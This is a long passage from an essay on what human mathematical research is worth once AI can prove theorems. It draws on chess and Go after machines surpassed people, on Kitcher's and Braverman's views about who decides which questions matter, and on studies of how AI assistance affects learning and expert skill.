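
Hurka largely concedes this. He uses games to show that a process can have value whatever it leads to, but he also thinks that games are a lesser good for that reason. Liberating a country is a greater achievement than winning an equally difficult chess tournament, and not only because it benefits other people. If people could cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still go through all the procedures of medicine, but they could not really cure anyone. Hurka says they would miss "the distinctive good of producing intrinsic goods that would not otherwise exist".

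That standard seems too strict, because taken literally it would disqualify most of the multiple discoveries that Merton studied. A lifeguard who rescues a swimmer has saved a life even if a second lifeguard was getting ready to dive in, but she can't save someone who is already on the beach. The four people who refuted the sum-product conjecture were like the first lifeguard. A model could have done it without them, but they did it first and other people learned the answer from them. Someone who proves the Riemann Hypothesis next year will be too late to do the same, because the problem will already have been solved.

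Even so, rediscovering a proof is less trivial than getting a ball in a hole. When Jean-François Champollion deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s, he made it possible for others to read them. A person who learns to read hieroglyphs today does nothing comparable for others, but hardly anyone would call the skill trivial. Similarly, someone who works out why the Riemann Hypothesis is true will gain an understanding of something important.

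This answers only part of the objection, because nobody has to learn hieroglyphs from the Rosetta Stone, and a good teacher would be much quicker. The understanding is serious, but it doesn't require the obstacles. Overcoming them is what makes the work an achievement, and that would be true even if the theorem were unimportant. Someone who rediscovers a result can have both the understanding and the achievement, and may reasonably want both, but can't have the experience of telling everyone else something new.

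### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess players have had the longest time to adjust to machines that can beat them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a free phone app can now beat any human player. Boaz Barak writes in *Math after AI* that chess is "actually thriving". The website Chess.com passed 100 million accounts in December 2022, after lockdowns and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* had brought in many beginners. That figure counts accounts rather than active players, and the drama may have affected it more than computers did. But stronger machines clearly did not drive people away. The Decoder reports that Kasparov has said AI hasn't hurt chess and people still want to follow human players.

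Machines have even made chess easier to watch. Broadcasts show a computer's assessment beside the board, so a beginner can see a grandmaster's blunder before the grandmaster notices it.

They have also made cheating much easier, and organisers have had to defend the game's rules. Players may not carry phones at official tournaments without permission. In 2019 the Latvian grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught using one in a toilet, and the international federation banned him for six years and took away his title. In 2020 the Korean Go authorities suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using AI in an online game.

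Such rules work because a game lasts a few hours and officials can watch the players. Nobody can watch a mathematician for three years, or tell from a finished proof who found it. A contest in unaided mathematics would probably have to resemble the International Mathematical Olympiad, with short problems in a supervised room. Barak expects recreational and competitive mathematics to have different standards from the academic field. That seems right, but a supervised contest lasting an afternoon would leave out most of what makes research hard.

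The best-known case is Lee Sedol, a Go player who lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016 and retired in November 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Competitiveness was only part of the reason. According to *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (연, 2026), AI had changed what it meant to be a Go professional, and Lee had assumed that his role included advancing the technique of the game. *Article* (smatovic, 2026), a chess forum discussion, includes Lee's remark to MIT Technology Review that he had "learned Go as an art" and that copying moves from an answer key is not art.

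So Lee had thought of himself partly as a researcher. A player who only wanted to beat other people could carry on after AlphaGo much as before, but one who wanted to show the world how Go should be played had lost that role to a machine. Lee's case is therefore closer to a mathematician's than one would expect from how well professional Go is doing.

Professional Go players who kept playing got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own best move. The quality of human play had barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

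The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in their records. After AI arrived, players made this move earlier and more successfully. Before AI, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60.

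Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had simply memorised the machine's moves, as Lee's remark about answer keys suggests. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 some 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

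This is good evidence that people learned more from the machines than lists of moves, but it isn't conclusive. The study compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them. It also covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and the grading program was similar to those professionals study with. Lee now sounds more cheerful about learning from AI. 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports him saying that Go has shown how quickly people improve when they understand and study it. He compared the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo, the current world number one, to that between heaven and earth.

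In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points at the start. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says professionals usually lose about nine in ten such games against a leading program. Shin lost the first game, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. In the second, he played a notoriously complicated corner sequence perfectly because he had memorised the answers from KataGo. Morse thought KataGo played less aggressively than it should have in a handicap game, and said the sponsors planned to make it stronger the following year.

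Go players had lost the even contest with machines for good, so they designed an uneven one that a person could win and that other people wanted to watch. Mathematicians can't do the same with an open problem. They could limit the machine's computing time, but if it solved the problem anyway, that problem would no longer be open for a person to solve.

### Why a theorem is not a game of Go

Every game of Go starts with an empty board, but a proof settles a question for everyone. Chess players do face something like a researcher's loss, because they also study openings, where a strong new idea surprises people only once and computers now do much of the work.

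Correspondence chess may be the fairest comparison with research. Players work at home, have days for each move, and may use computers under the rules of its international federation. At the highest level, nearly every game now ends in a draw. The popular form of chess keeps machines out by having two people play in a room with a clock, but research has never been done under those conditions.

Spectators also pay for chess and Go. Two wealthy Korean fans sponsored Shin's match, and millions of people can enjoy a game they would play badly themselves. A mathematical proof, by contrast, can take years, and perhaps only twenty people can follow it. Mathematicians have relied for funding on the belief that their results are worth having, and nobody has yet tried paying thousands of them as performers.

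Chess and Go show that a person can be worse than a machine at something and still find it worth doing. Akshay Venkatesh made a similar point about being worse than other people at the July panel that Quanta Magazine recorded. When he arrived at graduate school, he met students who were much better at mathematics than him and thought he would never be as good. He was still glad to study a beautiful subject, and said "I'm happy to spend my life this way".

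Venkatesh later won a Fields Medal, so he had underestimated his own prospects. But thousands of mathematicians have judged their prospects as he did, but correctly, and stayed in the field. Being the best can't have been what made the work worthwhile for them.

The best mathematicians had limited time, so they left many good problems for everybody else. Machines may take those problems away, because a company can run as many copies of its best model as it can afford. Venkatesh's story is a good answer to Lee's complaint that even the number one player would no longer be at the top, but most of those thousands of mathematicians also expected to add something of their own to the subject, as Lee once expected to add to Go.

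## Who decides which questions matter

People who can no longer compete with machines at proving theorems might still contribute by choosing which theorems are worth proving. Some mathematicians think this will be their main job from now on.

### Why truth is not enough

There are endlessly many truths, and most aren't worth finding. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor imagines two doors. Behind one is the distance between two grains of sand. Behind the other is the fact that stars form when clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Anyone would pick the second, and philosophers usually conclude that inquiry aims at significant truths rather than at truth alone. Treanor distrusts this argument because the fact about stars may just contain more truth. But a catalogue of the distances between all the grains on a beach would contain an enormous amount of truth, and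 hardly anyone would want it.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that nobody can rank truths without referring to somebody's interests. Magnus (2008) argues in *Regarding scientific significance* that a truth isn't important just because it leads to others, since some truths lead only to more trivia. Counting truths doesn't help either, since almost any line of research could produce infinitely many. For example, a computer could prove a million new theorems today just by adding pairs of large numbers.

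Kitcher pictures significance as a graph, with arrows from questions that matter to other questions that matter because of them. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis, researchers studied how the disease varied with climate and season, because the pattern might have helped them find the cause. Once they had the bacterium, the arrow from curing syphilis to this question disappeared. The question stopped mattering, even though its answer was still true and people still wanted to cure the disease.

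The questions at the top of the graph must get their importance from somewhere else. Some serve practical aims, such as health. Others, such as what the past was like or what is out in space, are just interesting. Kitcher attributes this interest to a natural curiosity that depends on people's abilities and culture. Magnus, who gives the example of a child gazing up at a fossil Tyrannosaurus, complains that Kitcher leaves this curiosity largely unanalysed. Pure mathematics relies heavily on such curiosity. Few people would have cared where the zeros of the zeta function lie if they hadn't been curious about prime numbers.

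### Moving the goalposts

In his essay *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, published on 4 December 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman says mathematicians used to rely on familiar measures for most judgements of value. A lemma mattered if it helped to reach an established goal or solve a notoriously hard problem. Now that machines can solve hard problems on demand, he says, mathematicians have to decide for themselves what counts as good research and "which questions are worth talking about".

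Critics say mathematicians move the goalposts whenever AI does something impressive. Braverman replies that moving them is part of the job. He writes that if someone invented alchemy at noon and the price of gold collapsed by dinner, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts.

The comparison with gold fits prestige better than significance. Gold is expensive because it is scarce, but an explanation of how the primes are spaced would be just as interesting if it cost a dollar. A proof is now weaker evidence that its author is talented or that the question was deep. Baker (2026) similarly says in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that mathematicians have long used some of the things they value as proxies for others, without thinking clearly about the differences.

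When AI makes proofs easy to produce, deciding which ones deserve attention also becomes more important. Mathematicians can't study hundreds of AI proofs as closely as Dana Moshkovitz studied one.

Braverman's argument relies on the claim that machines have no authority to settle what people will find important, though his essay could also be read as claiming that machines can't predict it. He calls people "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased", and says they are not competing with AI, even over who proposes the best questions.

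### Whether machines have taste

Many people argue that machines can't predict what people will find important. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* calls deciding which questions are worth asking one of the most distinctly human acts in research. At the July panel that Quanta Magazine recorded, Steven Strogatz said he had heard mathematicians claim that people still have better taste than machines. He thought this was true "only for the short term" and that AI would ask questions people find interesting. In *Math after AI*, Boaz Barak warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed.

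Ravi Vakil was more doubtful. He told the panel that AI can improve at anything it has enough examples of, whereas mathematicians train students to handle situations unlike any they have seen. He offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel within three years, and he doubted that anyone could mechanise mathematical beauty. But he pointed out that two mathematicians from completely different school systems can hear about a new theorem and both find it amazing. If they agree, their taste probably follows patterns, and a model might learn those patterns even if nobody can write them down.

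Alex Kontorovich gave a better reason for doubt. He said that people value the same result differently, and that he has sometimes dismissed a result, then learned more about it and realised it was a breakthrough. To match good taste, a model would therefore have to predict what people will think of a result after they have studied it, which is harder than predicting their first reaction but doesn't look impossible.

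AI's successes in 2026 are little evidence of its taste in problems, because people had already chosen most of the problems it solved, including many that Paul Erdős posed. Kontorovich remarked that a machine that solves 1% of 1,000 such problems will produce ten good papers. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, calls the view behind this the checklist model, in which mathematics advances when someone solves a problem that people have listed as important. A system could solve every problem on the list without showing that it can choose important problems itself. Kasirzadeh contrasts the checklist model with a view of progress as open-ended and tied to people's purposes, desires and experience.

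Still, it is risky to base the case for human research on the assumption that machines will never develop taste. Mathematicians who said machines would never produce proofs have seen the past year's results count against them.

### Whether authority survives prediction

Suppose Strogatz is right, and a model can predict exactly which questions people will find worthwhile. That ability wouldn't give the model any authority over what they care about. A waiter who always guesses what a customer will order doesn't gain the right to order for her. His guesses are right only because they match what she wants, and if she changes her mind, his guess is wrong. So Braverman's argument still holds even if machines develop taste.

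Even if people have the final say over which questions matter, they may have little left to do. Mathematicians may stop considering alternatives if a model consistently suggests good questions, and if they accept every suggestion, their authority over mathematics would be only formal.

People's authority is also more limited than it seems. It is strongest at the top of Kitcher's graph, where people care about a question for its own sake. Further down, a question's importance depends on whether answering it would help answer others, which is a matter of fact. Researchers' fondness for the question about syphilis and climate couldn't make it useful for finding a cause they already knew. Much of what mathematicians call taste consists of hunches about such facts, for instance that a certain lemma will lead to a whole theory. A machine may be better at judging such facts, and overruling it in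 the name of human authority would then make no more sense than overruling a calculator.

Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science divides the work in a similar way. He imagines people learning about one another's preferences and agreeing on priorities. Experts then propose projects that would serve those priorities, and people vote on which to pursue. After the research, they decide how to use the results. In his view, research should end up matching what these discussions would have recommended, but he doesn't suggest that anyone should actually hold them. Machines could take over the experts' part while the public kept its own.

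Kitcher and Braverman disagree about who decides which questions matter. When Braverman writes that a machine can't decide what matters to "us", he mostly means mathematicians, whereas Kitcher means the whole community. Longino, in *Science and the Common Good*, writes that Kitcher's well-ordered science puts the research agenda and the applications under public control, but not the methods. According to a review of his later book *Science in a Democratic Society*, Kitcher thinks people should defer to scientists on questions of fact, but that nobody is an expert on value judgements. If so, mathematicians can decide what to discuss in their seminars, but they have no more authority than a machine to tell taxpayers what is worth funding.

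Baker sees no consensus among mathematicians about whether their goal is understanding, new truths, beauty, usefulness or training students. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* notes that it has been decades since a central authority could prescribe how to do mathematics.

After OpenAI's October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replied by imagining the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving pages of strange formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught genius, and asking him who had requested them. This is a good answer because people can decide that a question matters after seeing the answer, so the authority to judge results doesn't imply a right to commission them.

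Machines may influence the people who judge which questions matter, though. Akshay Venkatesh told the July panel that using machines will quickly change what mathematicians find interesting. If the same models suggest the questions and shape the tastes of the people who approve them, that approval will be much weaker evidence that the questions are good.

### Choosing without doing the work

Braverman says mathematicians acquired their judgement through years of learning to do mathematics, and that a community is a credible reference point only when plenty of its members are doing the work. If so, it would be a mistake for mathematicians to leave all the proofs to machines and only choose which questions matter.

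Kontorovich's example was Carl Friedrich Gauss, who made long tables of primes by hand. As he worked, Gauss noticed that near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about one in 7 near 1,000 and one in 14 near a million. Attempts to explain this pattern led to much of modern number theory, including the Riemann hypothesis. Kontorovich suggested that Gauss might never have noticed the pattern if a machine had made the tables, though Kontorovich would still choose to have the machine.

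Gauss might also have noticed the pattern in tables that someone else had made. Film critics can judge films without directing any, but they have to watch a lot of them. Kontorovich changed his mind when he learned more about a result, which doesn't always require proving something new. So people probably don't need to produce theorems to judge them well. But they do need to know the subject in detail, as do people who check machines' work, and someone who reads only a list of solved problems would choose questions badly.

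### Hardy's mistake about number theory

Scientists often defend curiosity-driven research by saying nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. Hardy's 1940 remark about number theory and war has become the standard example of a bad prediction.

RSA, an encryption method published in 1977, shows what he missed, because it relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in the 1760s. Suppose someone picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4 secretly, a sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out that the decoding exponent is 7. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, which are very hard to recover from their product.

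Kontorovich gave the panel an example that took even longer to prove useful. For about 2,000 years, mathematicians wondered whether Euclid's axiom about parallel lines followed from his other axioms. The question seemed useless, but it eventually led to the geometry Einstein used in general relativity. In *Unacceptable Images*, Kitcher adds that breeding experiments on fruit flies led to medical genetics, and abstract work on computation led to the word processor and the internet.

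Barak concludes that replacing curious people with "artificial scholarly communities" any time soon would be unwise. Even if machines chose questions equally well, nobody could confirm it, because the benefits would take too long to appear.

This is a reasonable argument for caution, but the famous cases don't show how often curiosity leads to something useful, because people remember RSA and forget the theorems that nobody ever used. The cases also support curiosity in general rather than human curiosity, since a machine that explored many strange questions might find useful ones too.

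If machines can prove a theorem within hours of cryptographers needing it, there is also less reason to prove it two centuries in advance. But cryptographers still have to know what to ask for. The inventors of RSA knew enough number theory to see that they could use it to encrypt messages, and someone who had never studied the subject might not have thought to ask.

Finally, unpredictability doesn't help anyone choose between questions, since any question might turn out to be useful. In the early 1990s American physicists wanted public money for the superconducting supercollider, an enormous machine for smashing particles together. They argued that it would continue a line of research that had already revealed atoms, electrons and quarks. Politicians funded the much cheaper Human Genome Project and refused to pay for the supercollider. Kitcher's "scientific faithful", people who think knowledge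 outweighs almost any practical concern, call that decision short-sighted. Kitcher thinks they haven't shown that knowledge is worth that much.

### Whether AI has narrowed what scientists study

If curiosity pays off in unexpected places, science should study a wide range of topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. The model's labels agreed well with those of human experts, and it identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

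Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured how widely each batch was spread. The spread was typically 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that people crowded around popular results without engaging with each other's work. The most likely explanation was that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding priority explained little of the clustering.

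The difference in range is small and hard to interpret. Papers that use the same methods share some vocabulary, which may put them closer together even when their subjects differ. A narrow set of papers also doesn't narrow science as a whole unless it displaces other work, and less than 1% of papers could hardly displace much. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, since ambitious scientists or those with plenty of data may be more likely to use AI.

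The study also provides little evidence about the systems that alarmed mathematicians in 2026. It leaves out mathematics and computer science, and much of what it counts as AI is older statistical software. Its results for the period since ChatGPT's release are preliminary.

AlphaFold had nearly the opposite effect. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after biologists got AlphaFold's predictions in July 2021, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early-stage drug development hadn't yet shown a similar shift.

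These findings are consistent with each other if scientists choose questions for which data are available. Most AI tools need existing data, but AlphaFold supplied data on neglected proteins. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that researchers who work on socially important problems with little data could be at a disadvantage. In mathematics, the neglected questions may be those that nobody has yet stated precisely enough to list.

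### Who controls the computers

At the end of the July panel, an audience member worried that private companies control AI and that only researchers with money will get the best models. Kontorovich, who is helping to build open models for mathematics, replied that such models are behind but catching up. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians, defends their field's autonomy.

The companies seem to have limited control over which ordinary problems get studied, because a university department can afford to compute results for questions it chooses itself. They have more control over the hardest problems, since no department could have paid for the attempts that settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

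The companies also choose problems for their own reasons. Kontorovich said the companies value theorems because they are "great at marketing", and expected that the companies would soon need to show other kinds of value. A company choosing problems for marketing will favour famous ones over obscure ones that might teach mathematicians more. If mathematics stops being useful for marketing, mathematicians will keep whatever tools they can still afford, but companies may no longer spend large sums on their questions.

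The mathematician Michael Harris calculates in *Knowledge Collapse*, an essay for Boston Review, that the market value of AI companies and start-ups working on mathematics would pay for 200 doctorates in the subject every year for 500 years. He compares that with the places lost to cuts in graduate programmes. The comparison exaggerates what these firms could do for students, because a company can't spend its market value, but they can certainly outspend any mathematics department.

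Scientists have always depended on funders. Physicists, for example, had to ask politicians to pay for the supercollider. They lost, but they could argue their case in public, and voters could remove the politicians who turned them down. A company, by contrast, can choose the next 4,000 problems it works on without asking anyone.

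## How doing research trains people to judge it

If Braverman is right about where mathematicians get their judgement, research has an instrumental value that doesn't depend on its results, because struggling with problems makes people better at judging, using and questioning answers, including a machine's. People who are handed the answers may not improve in this way.

### Three uses of a forklift

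At the July panel that Quanta Magazine recorded, Alex Kontorovich described three scenes he uses to explain this to his students. In the first, a worker uses a forklift to load heavy pallets onto a truck. In the second, a trainee moves pallets that don't need moving, because she is learning to drive the forklift. In the third, someone at the gym puts 200 pounds on the bench press and does ten repetitions with the forklift.

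An engineer who needs the value of an integral may as well get it from a model. But a student assigned the same integral as homework is like someone lifting weights in a gym, and having a machine do the work defeats the purpose. Kontorovich doesn't need the answers to the homework he sets, and students could look them up long before AI. He wants them to work through the frustration until they have the stamina that difficult work takes.

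Doctoral supervisors often start students on a similar exercise. They take a theorem that holds in one situation and ask students to prove it in a slightly different one, where the supervisors are fairly sure it also holds. Ravi Vakil told the panel that these problems are perfect for training because students have to really understand the theorem to adapt it, but that models can now solve them too. Kontorovich replied that students still learn how the theorem works by changing it a little.

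Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows what he means. If you multiply any list of primes together and add 1, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. You can then try to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. If you multiply a list of these primes together, then multiply by 4 and subtract 1, the result also leaves remainder 3. Its prime factors can't all leave remainder 1, because the product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. So at least one factor leaves remainder 3, and it isn't on the list.

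The proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 can't be adapted in the obvious way to primes that leave remainder 1. Start with the list containing only 5, multiply by 4 and add 1, and the result is 21, which is 3 × 7. Both factors are new primes, but both leave remainder 3. There are also infinitely many primes that leave remainder 1, but proving it takes another idea. A student who gets stuck here finds out which fact about remainders the first proof relied on, and may never notice that fact if a model supplies correct proofs of both results.

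The redundancy argument doesn't threaten training as a reason for doing mathematics, since nobody needed the trainee's results. For the same reason, the value of training doesn't show that students need unsolved problems. A supervisor could set a theorem that someone proved last year and hide the proof. An unsolved problem also teaches students to work without knowing whether the statement is true, and to judge when to give up. But a supervisor could imitate even that by having a model settle the question and keeping the answer secret.

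### What apprentices learn that papers leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that "we can know more than we can tell". He called the knowledge we can't put into words tacit knowledge, and thought people could pass it on only by example, from master to apprentice. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he describes a medical student watching a radiologist discuss shadows on a chest X-ray. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and suspects the experts of making things up. After a few weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the lungs, and then the scars and signs of disease in them.

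In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Journals had published the design, but nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned people who already had one.

Apprentices usually get this kind of teaching by doing the simple parts of the work. A doctoral student who writes the code for a simulation is there when the supervisor glances at a graph and says it can't be right. If a model writes the code, the supervisor saves a week and the student misses the remark, although nobody decided to stop teaching. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that the loss could eventually reach senior levels, leaving too few people with the deep judgement needed to lead a laboratory.

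A trial with patent lawyers gives this worry some support. The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, was for juniors and experts to draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, in two sessions three months apart. Raters who didn't know which drafts had involved AI would then grade them. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports the results for 133 lawyers at 11 firms. Juniors improved the most while they had AI, but when the researchers took it away, the seniors had almost all of the remaining advantage. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to learn from the machine's drafts, while the juniors only used them.

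### Experiments on students and programmers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided about 1,000 students in Turkish high-school mathematics classes into three groups. One practised alone, one with GPT-4, and one with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints but not answers. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than those working alone, but then scored 17% worse on a test taken without it. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than those working alone and did about as well as them on the test.

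The safeguards prevented the harm, but students who did far better in practice did no better on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly misjudged what all three groups had learned.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter experiments on 1,222 adults. In one, some people worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others worked without it, and then everyone did three more problems without help. The AI group solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

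The comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could meet that requirement by copying answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank. People with AI solved 71% and people without it solved 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most people in the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some of the gap may reflect how hard people tried.

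Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored about 63.5% on an unaided test straight afterwards, while the others scored 56.3%. A week later the AI group was still ahead, by 53.9% to 50.0%, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. In 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes pooled, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

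How students used AI seems to matter. Most of the undergraduates had it explain things, and they kept much of their gain. The few who had it do the work for them handed in excellent essays, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's. These students made up 9% of the AI users, probably six or seven people, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

Programmers are closer to researchers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin had software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. Engineers who used AI to help them understand the code did better than those who delegated the work to it.

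Fan considers it likely but unproven that AI harms learning when it does the thinking and helps when the learner does. Experimenters have assigned people different kinds of help but never how much thinking they do, so any link between thinking and learning may arise because better students ask for more explanations. The experiments also lasted from minutes to a school term, while a doctorate takes years, and none followed people learning to do research.

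### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Experienced people could also lose judgement if they stop using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths, but used it only on certain days. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

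The drop is worrying, but the patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. But the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

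Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found polyps at least 5 millimetres across 29.7% of the time before AI and 30.0% of the time after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found them more often while they had AI, but the researchers could not show that they had learned anything lasting from it. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

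Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have become less watchful because they usually had its help. If so, they had lost a habit of attention that returns when doctors permanently stop using AI, which is a smaller loss than forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. That loss of attention would still matter to anyone who uses AI every day and checks its work, as many mathematicians now do.

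### Whether society needs people who can follow the reasoning

Braverman thinks these skills matter even if machines do all the research, because nobody can govern a world where machines do most of the thinking if everyone defers to them. He therefore argues that mathematicians, and many more people who are comfortable with numbers, should be spread through industry, government and daily life as "a form of defense in depth". Avigad similarly argues that mathematics lets people ask a machine for reasons in a form they can check themselves.

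How many people this takes depends on how they check. Suppose each reader of an AI's argument has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they read it independently, 44 readers have a 99% chance of catching it between them. If all 44 have the same model summarise the argument, they may be little more likely to catch the flaw than one reader. So a few dozen independent readers could protect everyone from a flaw in a single important argument, but a country has a great many arguments to read, in hospitals, banks and ministries as well as journals.

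Research mathematicians can't read all the results machines produce. Braverman estimates that American universities have about 8,000 research mathematicians, or roughly one for every 40,000 people. They could teach the people who do the reading, but most of those people will never need to prove a new theorem. An official who has to question a forecast needs to know statistics, have some experience of forecasts going wrong, and be confident enough to say when one looks wrong. Courses and supervised work can provide these without original research.

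Doing research seems to matter more for specialists. Dana Moshkovitz could make sense of the AI's Unique Games proof because she knew where earlier attempts had got stuck. She probably couldn't have learned that from a textbook, since textbooks mostly leave out failed attempts. A society that wants people who can question a machine's results at the frontier of research probably has to let some people do research there, though it may not need many.

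Machine checking could reduce the number further. Nobody has to follow every line of a proof that Lean accepts, provided someone understands what it proves. But most public decisions don't rest on theorems. If a model recommends closing a hospital ward, a computer can check the arithmetic but not whether last year's admissions are a good guide to next year's. A second model could evaluate that assumption, perhaps better than most officials would. If the two models reached different conclusions, though, officials who couldn't follow either model's reasoning would have little basis for choosing between them.

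People cross bridges without checking the engineering because bridges rarely collapse. A good record could justify trusting a model in the same way when its mistakes would soon be noticed. Such a record is less reassuring for rare decisions, or for those whose effects take decades to appear. Human competence is most useful as a safeguard in those cases. This is a good reason to teach many people to think carefully, but a weaker reason to pay thousands of them to prove theorems.

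### The calculator reply

People have worried about losing skills to machines before. Vakil reminded the panel of the debates over pocket calculators, many of which he considers silly. People no longer make long tables by hand, but they still develop a sense of number, and he thinks the people who are best with a calculator are also the best without one. On this view, when a new tool takes over the drudgery, people stop practising it and get better at something harder.

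The evidence on calculators mostly supports him. In 2003, Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of schoolchildren and found that calculators didn't hinder the development of mathematical skills, and that they improved both calculation and problem-solving when pupils could also use them in tests. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found one exception. Average pupils of nine or ten who used calculators heavily seemed to get worse at basic arithmetic, which they were supposed to be learning at that age.

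That exception may be a better guide to AI than the general rule. A student who uses a calculator for long division still has to decide what to divide, but Fan points out that students hand the higher-order work to AI as well. In 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the two kinds of thinking students delegated most were creating and analysing.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that the effect of automation on a job depends on whether the remaining tasks need more expertise or less. *LAIbor Economics* (Autor, 2026) contrasts accounting, where software took over supporting tasks and left the expert work, with ride-hailing, where automation removed the need for expertise and left the driving. A mathematician who has a model do routine calculations is like the accountant. One who prompts a model and passes on proofs that neither the mathematician nor the model could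 explain to a colleague is closer to the driver.

A task that is routine for a supervisor can be an important part of a student's training. A supervisor loses little by having a model adapt a theorem to a slightly different case, and gains time for harder questions. But doing that work may be the only way for a student to find out how the theorem works. AI could therefore make existing experts more skilled while reducing the number of people who become experts, and for some years the published research would look better than ever.

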